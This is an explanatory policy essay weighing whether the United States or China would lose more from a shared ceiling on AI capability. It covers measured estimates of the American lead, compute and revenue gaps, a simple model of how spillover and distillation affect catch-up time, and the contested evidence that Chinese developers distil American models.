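# Who would lose more from a ceiling on AI capability, the United States or China

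## What a capability ceiling is and what it means to lose from one

A capability ceiling is an agreed level of AI capability that no developer may exceed. Several groups have proposed that the United States and China adopt one together, mostly for fear that systems much stronger than today's could escape human control. These two countries matter most because they produce most of the strongest systems, with American companies some months ahead. Whether either government would accept a ceiling depends partly on what it expects to lose, and people in Washington and Beijing have given opposite accounts of which country would lose more.

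Politicians and analysts disagreed in September 2026 about which country a slowdown would help, after Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Three days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted a telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, who suggested that a slowdown would stop China from taking the lead. Ma said American firms had watched Chinese models improve quickly, and that when staying ahead gets harder "you want everyone else to slow down".

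Both men could be right, because they were talking about different things. Johnson seems to have meant American companies stopping while Chinese ones continue. Ma was reacting to an essay in which, as Qi notes, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under that package, America would slow down and China might slow down more. Neither man was complaining about a limit that binds both countries at an agreed level, so we can't infer from their complaints who would lose from one.

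### Ceilings, pauses and speed limits

Three proposals recur in this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially lasting decades, to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the two governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group usually calls it "Plan A" and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In his September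 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower growth in capability through outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time.

The MIRI draft and Plan A both describe a ceiling, but under Plan A the two countries would first raise AI capability together, at the same rate, and then hold it for about a decade at the level of top human geniuses, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text. Amodei mostly proposes pacing rather than a ceiling. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and two months later his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. He comes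 closest to a ceiling with the full pause at the top of his ladder of possible deals with China, which starts with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

Slowing AI development causes different losses from putting a ceiling on it. Amodei wants a legal waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. If a company would otherwise release a new generation every six months, and we pessimistically add the full 90 days, each generation takes about nine months. In ten years the company gets through thirteen generations instead of twenty. That is a substantial delay, but no level of capability is permanently off limits, and a country that is ahead can stay ahead throughout.

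Holding back finished models is an even weaker measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats it as separate from pacing, because a company that tests a model for an extra six months before release can keep building stronger ones in the meantime.

The line between a ceiling and a temporary pause is less clear. While a pause lasts, it has the same effect as a ceiling at today's level. OpenAI's decision in the summer of 2026 to stop its biggest training run for a few weeks, which 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts, was a pause because everyone expected the run to start again. That expectation changes behaviour. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who are confident an agreement will lapse on a fixed date can spend the wait preparing for a bigger effort afterwards.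 The country that can build more data centres in the interval would presumably come out of such a pause stronger. Under most proposals, long limits would also end eventually, usually once researchers have made the technology safe enough, so in practice a ceiling is a limit with no known end date.

A limit on training compute is the measure people most often mistake for a capability ceiling. Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. Drafters like to write limits in terms of compute because it can be counted, whereas capability is hard or impossible to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contrasts AI with planes and missiles on this point and describes present measurements of capability as imprecise and often wrong. Chips, by contrast, are expensive and specialised, and frontier training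 needs thousands of them.

A fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year, because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Finke concludes that a cap on compute would not pause AI development even if it were set below the amounts that companies commonly use now. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year (a round number, for illustration), then after three years a training run at the cap would do the work of a run eight times as large at the start. A compute limit alone would therefore let the capability ceiling rise at a rate nobody has agreed on. This is why Scher and colleagues add a ban on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

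### A freeze or a common ceiling

Even a true ceiling can mean two different deals. Suppose the best American system scores 100 on some scale of capability and the best Chinese system scores 90.

- Under a freeze, the United States stays at 100 and China stays at 90.
- Under a common ceiling at 100, the United States stays at 100 and China climbs to 100.

A freeze holds each country at its current capability, which preserves the gap between them. A common ceiling sets one level for all countries, and those below it may keep advancing until they reach it. "Stop AI where it is now" could describe either policy, which I suspect causes much of the confusion in public debate.

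A common ceiling can also be set above both countries' current capability. If it is set at 130, both keep advancing, the United States presumably reaches it first, and China catches up afterwards. The American lead, meaning the number of months by which the best American systems precede Chinese ones of equal capability, persists during the advance but disappears once both countries are at the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason Beijing might agree to Plan A: China is currently behind, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

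The MIRI draft falls between the two kinds of deal. It would limit new training equally for everyone but leave existing AI in use, so at first each country would keep roughly what it had. Scher and colleagues still list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

### What counts as a loss

A country's loss from a ceiling is the value it expects without the ceiling minus the value it expects with it:

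loss = value expected without the ceiling − value expected with the ceiling

If the result is negative, the country gains. Half of this definition refers to a future that will not happen if the ceiling is adopted, and people imagine that future very differently. Donald Trump compares any limit with an American victory when he says "whoever wins AI, wins", a line WYSO also reported. Rendall and colleagues object that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. The same ceiling would seem to take away little if the alternative were defeat. And if Washington expects to stay ahead while Beijing expects to catch up, each is measuring its loss from a future that the other thinks unlikely. They cannot both be right, so at least one of them is overestimating its loss.

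Four things go into the value on each side of the subtraction.

Frontier income is the profit and market value that a country's firms have because their systems are better than anyone else's. It depends on that lead, so a shared ceiling can destroy it even if the systems keep working as well as before.

Use value is what an economy gains from applying AI, whoever built it. A ceiling would take away much less of this than people tend to assume. 80,000 Hours points out that if all work on more powerful models stopped tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Gains from adoption, the spread of AI use through firms, factories and public services, would therefore continue for some time. A country would forgo the additional gains from stronger systems, which could be large. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace"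 AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour.

Military and political position is the hardest of the four to quantify. Rendall and colleagues report the view that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, perhaps by finding an adversary's missile submarines or building a missile defence without gaps. They also report doubts that countermeasures might defeat such schemes and that espionage might make any advantage short-lived. A government that believes the first view will think almost nothing could justify giving up a lead, while one that accepts the doubts will not.

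Avoiding catastrophe, whether a war provoked by an AI race or the loss of human control over AI, is a gain to set against the other three. Whether a country is better off with a ceiling depends on both the size of the risk and how much the country expects to gain from unlimited AI. Suppose a ceiling is worth 100 to a country and removes all risk of catastrophe (no real agreement would do so well). Without it, the country expects 150 if nothing goes wrong and zero if something does. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. At that figure, the future without a ceiling is worth 0.9 × 150 = 135, so the country loses 35 by accepting the ceiling. A second country that expects only 110 from unlimited AI gets 0.9 × 110 = 99 without the ceiling, so it gains 1 by accepting it. The first country would prefer the ceiling only if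 it believed the risk was above one in three, while the second would prefer it at any risk above one in eleven.

So two governments can agree completely about the danger and still disagree about the ceiling.

### Absolute and relative loss

An absolute loss, the kind discussed so far, is measured against a country's own prospects. Governments also compare themselves with each other. A relative loss is a worsening of one country's position compared with its rival's, and it can occur even when neither country loses in absolute terms. The values in the invented figures below cover income, use and safety. They leave out military and political position because it depends largely on the margin between the two countries, so including it and then also looking at the margin would count the same thing twice.

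| | Without the ceiling | With the ceiling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| China | 90 | 120 | +30 |
| American margin | 30 | 10 | −20 |

Both countries gain from this ceiling, perhaps because the risk of catastrophe falls, so the United States has no absolute loss. But it has a relative loss of 20, because its margin over China shrinks by two thirds. An American official who cares mainly about that margin would vote against the deal even though it leaves the United States better off.

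Differences in growth compound. Astral Codex Ten imagines AI-driven growth of 150 per cent a year in the United States and 100 per cent in China. If the two economies start out equal, the American one is about nine times as large after ten years. Although China's economy has grown to about a thousand times its original size, the blog still argues that a gap like this could set off another arms race, because the larger country could easily crush the smaller.

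## What the United States would give up

American companies build the most capable AI systems, and most of what the United States could lose from a ceiling comes from that lead. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at four to eight months. Journalists that year reported both that it had vanished and that it was about to grow, partly because people measure it in very different ways.

### How long the lead is

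Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one capability score per model. To measure how far Chinese models trail American ones on a given day, its researchers take the best Chinese score and count back to the last day when no American model had beaten it, treating differences of a point or less as ties. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

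The gap moves a lot around that average. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a stronger model, then drops suddenly. Measuring it also requires some approximation, because there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. An analyst can use the nearest American model above or below that score, or fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

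In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated so far. CAISI (2026) estimated the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together, as one might for students and exam questions, and concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose to report had suggested a gap closer to two months. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with unpublished questions.

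CAISI is part of a government department that also promotes American AI, so readers might distrust its findings. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST, its parent agency, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the V4 results, and DeepSeek conceded in its own technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

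*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail closed ones at hacking. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, and even for hacking the narrowing may not have lasted. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind.

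Some of the most quoted figures are percentages, which make the two countries look almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, 2026). In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1.

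The percentage gap between two models' test scores doesn't measure how many months separate them, and it depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, but solved only 46 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek's.

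Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the American lead at the end of 2026. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had reported in November that it might grow to nine. People have announced the end of the lead at least twice, in January 2025 after DeepSeek's breakthrough and in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot presented a new Kimi model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead may have collapsed because Kimi outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular leaderboard, but Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. The half-year estimate measures how long ago American systems were as capable as Chinese ones are now. China might need more or less time than that to catch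 up if American progress stopped.

### The compute and money behind it

The American advantage in compute is far larger. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's database, puts China's share of the world total at about 11 per cent, which would make the ratio at most eight to one. That share is measured in electrical power, though, and China's less efficient chips do less computing per gigawatt. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, so the ratio depends on whether one counts the chips they own or the chips they use.

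Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China also relies heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

Investment is harder to compare because counts of private money leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. The Stanford index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, according to Caixin Global. Anthropic puts Chinese state spending on AI and semiconductors together at "tens of billions of dollars." Individual companies are easier to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI outspent them by an even wider margin.

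All this compute has given the United States a lead of only about half a year in capability. But after a ceiling, the owners of the chips could still use them to run existing models for more customers. In that sense, a ceiling would take away less of the American advantage in hardware than of the advantage in capability.

### Frontier income under a ceiling

American developers earn much more than Chinese ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The six leading Chinese developers make about $11 billion between them, with ByteDance first at $4 billion.

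Most of these sales could continue immediately after a ceiling came into force, but prices could fall. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge more than their Chinese rivals partly because their models are better, and they would eventually lose that advantage under a common ceiling. Under a freeze, they might keep it for years. American companies therefore have good reason to prefer a freeze, even though both deals would stop their models at the same level.

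Valuations depend much more on future progress. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars as they prepare to sell shares to the public, The Business Times reported. Suppose a company sells $40 billion a year and eventually keeps a quarter of that as profit, and its investors want a 10 per cent annual return (the last two figures are invented). If the profit never grew, the company would be worth

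$10 billion ÷ 0.10 = $100 billion.

Investors who pay a trillion dollars are paying $900 billion of that for growth. Some of that growth doesn't require better models, because many businesses have barely started using the current ones. The rest depends on selling capabilities that do not exist yet, and a ceiling would rule out those above the agreed level. The original $10 billion would also be at risk if competitors caught up and started a price war.

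Under a ceiling, data centres would hold their value better than AI developers would. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million high-end chip equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so most AI hardware was already being used for something other than their models. Demand for cloud services also exceeds supply. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027. If developers cancelled their largest training runs, cloud companies could probably rent much of that capacity to other customers.

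Plans for new data centres are more exposed. Stewart reports an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of frontier models at once, and nobody knows whether customers want that many. Stewart also reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. If that continued under a ceiling, customers would have to use about thirteen times as much AI each year for their spending to stay the same. Without a ceiling, many of them would move to newer, more expensive models. Prices might fall more slowly under a ceiling, since it would restrict some of the research that lowers them, but companies building data centres for 2029 or 2030 are relying on an enormous increase in use.

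A ceiling could cause the stock market to fall. When DeepSeek released its cheap and capable model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a single day, which 80,000 Hours calls the largest such loss in American history. Investors were reacting to one surprising competitor. An agreement to stop making models more capable would directly lower the expectations behind these share prices, though it would not shut down any data centre or take away any customer. Share prices already reflect expected profits, so adding the fall in the market to the lost profits would count the same American loss twice.

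### The lead Anthropic hopes for

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, claims that the United States could have a much longer lead than it has now. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls on chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. China has no models comparable to the new American ones until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has not closed the gaps in its controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind. China makes up for this by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

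The argument depends on the American advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers have still stayed close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic expects that if governments closed these routes, the shortage of compute would start to hold back the quality of Chinese models. The gap would then widen by itself, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments and developers increasingly use AI to build the next models.

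The lower end of the range has some independent support. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. A 24-month lead seems to also need the self-reinforcing effect in the argument, which the measurements do not show yet. The gap in December 2026 was about the same as its average since 2023.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being believed. It sells frontier models and is asking the government to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, punish the copying of its models and promote American AI abroad, each of which would probably increase its revenue. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, and executives at Chinese developers have complained about the same chip shortage. But the figure of 12 to 24 months is an interested company's view of what good policy could achieve, not a neutral forecast, and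 the paper says only that it "may be possible".

A government that accepts the claim will expect to lose much more from a ceiling, because it would give up the chance of a one- or two-year lead as well as the half-year lead it has. Anthropic also expects AI capable of transforming the economy by 2028, so a ceiling in 2027 would take effect just before the lead became most valuable.

Some officials may object to a common ceiling whether the US lead is six months or two years. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and she inferred from their policies that they wanted the lead to be as large as possible.

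The United States would also give up military advantage, most clearly in hacking. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a system like its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic also expects states to be able to deploy new abilities of this kind within weeks, so even a lead of a few months could give the leader time to attack first or to repair its own software before others can exploit the flaws. A ceiling would end the series of new weapons that the United States expects to get first. But American defenders would no longer have to prepare for a stronger class of attack every few months, so the net military loss would be smaller than the loss of the lead suggests.

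### Reasons the loss could be smaller

Some investors doubt that a lead in capability will ever be very profitable, because most customers do not need the best model. One told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of businesses' queries (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, said cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. On this view, AI models are becoming interchangeable, and a ceiling would take away profits that competition would soon remove anyway.

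A small share of queries can still bring in most of the money. If 95 queries out of 100 cost one cent each and the other five cost fifty cents each, those five bring in 72 per cent of the revenue. But the leader has to earn its premium quickly. At the rate of decline that Stewart reports, the going price of today's best performance falls by about 72 per cent in six months, about when a Chinese model should match it. American developers escape this by releasing better models, which a ceiling would eventually prevent.

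That makes the argument less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly ten times as much as six Chinese competitors that mostly charge less, which they would struggle to do if models were already interchangeable. Many customers evidently still pay for quality, or at least for a supplier they trust. A common ceiling would remove the difference in quality and could bring about the price competition that the argument treats as inevitable. China's home market, with more than 1,100 large language models, is already in a severe price war, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry there could stay unprofitable until 2030, The Business Times reported.

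A ceiling would also save money. Developers spend heavily on each new generation of models, largely because their competitors do. Late in 2025, Anthropic projected an operating loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. Without ever-larger training runs to fund, a developer with steady customers might become profitable much sooner.

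A ceiling would save the country less than it would save the developers. Much of what Anthropic spends on compute is income for American chip designers and cloud companies, which would lose sales if training runs were cancelled. The United States as a whole would save the electricity, the engineers' time and the chips, which could go to other work. This saving would still be larger in America than in China because American companies spend so much more on developing AI.

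Loss here is measured against the future without a ceiling. If China is about to catch up whatever Washington does, that future contains no American lead, so a ceiling would not take one away. This weakens the case of politicians who oppose any ceiling on the grounds that China is about to overtake the United States. If they are right about China, a freeze that kept the United States slightly ahead would be in its interest.

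China will probably take longer to catch up than some predict. Its models have stayed roughly half a year behind American ones since 2023 despite repeated predictions of parity, and the United States still has several times more compute. Even a temporary lead has value. If the lead brings in $20 billion a year (an invented figure) and would have lasted three more years, losing it today would cost up to $60 billion. The cost would be close to zero only if China would have caught up at about the time the ceiling took effect.

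## What happens to the American lead when the frontier stops

Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, but China would not necessarily need six months to catch up if American developers stopped work. This catch-up time depends on where China's progress comes from. A follower that does all its own research keeps going at full speed after the leader stops, while one that mostly learns from the leader slows down as less remains to learn.

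### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this difference into a simple model. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability every month, written a. The follower also benefits from spillover, which is knowledge passing from the leading developers to followers by any route, including published papers, distillation and theft. Spillover closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap every month. With a gap of G, the follower's speed is

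speed = a + δG.

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks, spillover shrinks with it, and the follower slows down. Its speed starts at a + δG and decays at the rate δ until it draws level, when nothing is left to learn and only a remains. The catch-up time T is therefore the solution of

(a + δG) × e^(−δT) = a.

Dividing both sides by a and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a.

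The ratio of spillover to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt is u. If u is 4, the follower was getting four times as much from the leader as from its own laboratories.

To compare T with the lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was covering a + δG a month, so a gap of G amounted to a lead of G ÷ (a + δG) months. Dividing T by that lead gives

T ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

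Without spillover, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months after the leader halts. The ratio rises with u, so the lead lasts longer the more the follower depends on the leader.

Gan's main example has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. A ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, which means that spillover supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. Putting those values into the formula gives this path:

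| Months after the halt | Gap left, in months of earlier progress | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's 12-month catch-up time is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that the model implies the 80 per cent share, which nobody has measured. The share also depends heavily on the length of the lead. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from spillover, and an eight-month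 lead would imply 58 per cent.

Running the formula in the other direction may be more useful. A six-month lead would last a little over eight months after an American halt if China gets half of its progress from spillover, and about fifteen months if it gets 90 per cent.

### Slowing down, and waiting while compute grows

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely. If it moves at a steady speed s, the gap changes by s − a − δG each month and settles at

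resting gap = (s − a) ÷ δ.

The United States keeps its lead as long as it moves faster than China's own research. If it moves more slowly than that, China eventually overtakes it, provided both keep going. In the 80 per cent case, China's own research runs at a fifth of the old speed, so the United States could cut its pace by almost four fifths without China ever passing it.

If the United States slowed to half speed, its lead would settle at a little over two months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of six. If it then stopped completely, China would catch up in about seven months instead of twelve. The lead is usually measured by how many months China is behind, and that number would fall only to about four and a half, because a slower leader takes longer to cover the same ground.

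The version above holds each country's research capacity constant. Gan also builds a fuller version that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Progress then speeds up as models improve, and compute doubles every six months. Research capacity takes a year to double, because doubling the chips does not double the research. Both versions start with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time.

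In this version, both countries stop and the follower later resumes in secret. If it resumes immediately, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of waiting it needs 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. The capability gap hasn't changed, but the follower's research capacity has quadrupled in two years, so it can close the gap in less than half the time.

Under a real agreement, compute might grow more slowly than Gan assumes, because companies that could no longer train stronger models would have less reason to buy chips. The growth of Chinese compute also depends on export controls. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to catch-up time at the start of a pause, and halving the rate of spillover adds 2.9 months. Protecting American models and research might therefore do more than tighter chip controls to preserve the American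 lead during a pause, although Gan does not estimate how difficult either would be.

### Three ways to stop

The table below uses the constant-speed formula, again for the 80 per cent case, to show how the gap would develop under a unilateral American halt, a freeze and a common ceiling. It sets the common ceiling a year's progress above the present American level and assumes that both countries advance towards it at their current speed.

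| Gap, in months of earlier progress | Start | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States halts alone | 6 | 0 | China ahead by 1.2 | China ahead by 2.4 |
| Freeze | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Common ceiling | 6 | 6 | 1.9 | 0 |

If the United States halts alone, China catches up after a year and then moves ahead slowly, since it has nobody left to copy. American opponents of a moratorium have this outcome in mind. The AI Futures Project, which recommends domestic limits even without a deal, replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It could, but if it waits until the end of the year, it will have no lead left when it restarts.

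A country could lose its lead during a halt and still win the race. In the fuller version of Gan's model, a leader that halts for three years while its rival continues is overtaken, but it still reaches the final milestone first, achieving AI that outperforms top human experts less than four months after restarting. It catches up because its compute keeps growing during the halt and, at the same level of capability, its research runs more than seven times as fast as the follower's. How much the United States would lose before then depends on what China could do with a temporary advantage, for instance in hacking.

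A freeze is the only one of the three that would preserve the gap in capability. The American lead would grow if measured in time, because after three years Chinese systems would be where American ones had been three and a half years earlier.

For the gap to hold, though, China would also have to stop learning from American models, which would remain on sale under most proposals. Checking that it had stopped would be difficult because distillation looks much like ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests. Under a freeze that bans new research but can't prevent copying, China would gradually catch up to the American level, where both countries would then be capped.

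Once the United States reaches a common ceiling, it must stop while China catches up, just as if it had halted alone, except that China must also stop at the ceiling. In this example, the United States would be alone at the ceiling for about a year, which is longer than its present lead of six months.

The terms of the agreement could shorten that year. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require developers to publish almost all of their research. If this doubled the share of the gap that spillover closes each month, China would catch up about eight months after the United States reached the limit. Plan A is meant to have this effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that slower and more transparent research would naturally let other companies and countries catch up. In the scenario, companies in several countries reach the agreed level, and AI becomes a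 commodity.

### How much China depends on American models

The United States would probably lose much less from either a unilateral halt or a common ceiling if most Chinese progress comes from spillover. Distillation is the form of spillover with the most public evidence, and most of that evidence comes from American companies and agencies.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

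MiniMax's quick reaction is good evidence that it valued access to the newest American model. The volume of exchanges is much weaker evidence of dependence. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, yet two months later it released V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. It may have used its exchanges better, needed distillation less, or distilled other companies' models, which Anthropic could not see.

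In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Expansión's *La guerra tecnológica escala* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

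China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. The ministry disputed that distillation is wrong but did not claim that Chinese companies never train on American outputs, and Chinese documents show that some do.

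Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, including academic papers, patents and recruitment notices, and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industrial use. The review, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also found that Beijing encourages the practice as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. In one project it describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba, according to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

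However, much of what Reuters found concerns smaller models that are cheap to run. Distillation can transfer selected skills to such a model, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much it contributes to China's best models.

Chinese developers also do original research. The blog post *America First* notes that they pioneered several techniques now central to American models, and that they stay within months of the frontier with fewer resources. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Without that measurement, estimates of Chinese dependence are mostly guesses.

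Some indirect evidence suggests that AI advances spill over considerably between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute should give the United States a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is about half a year, and the article finds no strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. Rapid spillover would explain the difference.

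The measured gap has stayed near half a year since 2023, which is also consistent with China relying on spillover from the United States. In Gan's model, a follower that relies on spillover settles at a fixed distance behind a steadily moving leader, because falling further behind gives it more to copy. But the gap would be just as steady if China did all its own research and happened to improve at the American rate.

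Compute figures suggest that Gan's follower may be too weak to represent China. The follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Estimates put the American advantage in compute at eight- to sixteenfold, so China has perhaps 6 to 12 per cent as much as the United States. Gan also models stronger followers, and by rough interpolation between those cases, one with that much compute would catch up in about eight to nine and a half months. This rough check assumes that both countries use their chips equally well and devote the same share to research, but it suggests that a year is a somewhat high estimate of the catch-up time.

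A more basic problem is that Chinese developers might behave differently after an American halt. They may be copying because it takes fewer resources, not because they can't invent. If the supply of new American models ended, they could move people and chips from distillation to original research, and the a in the formula would rise as spillover declined. A company that depends on a rival's discovery can still overtake that rival. Lawfare gives the example of OpenAI, which took the lead from Google by using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google had published in 2017.

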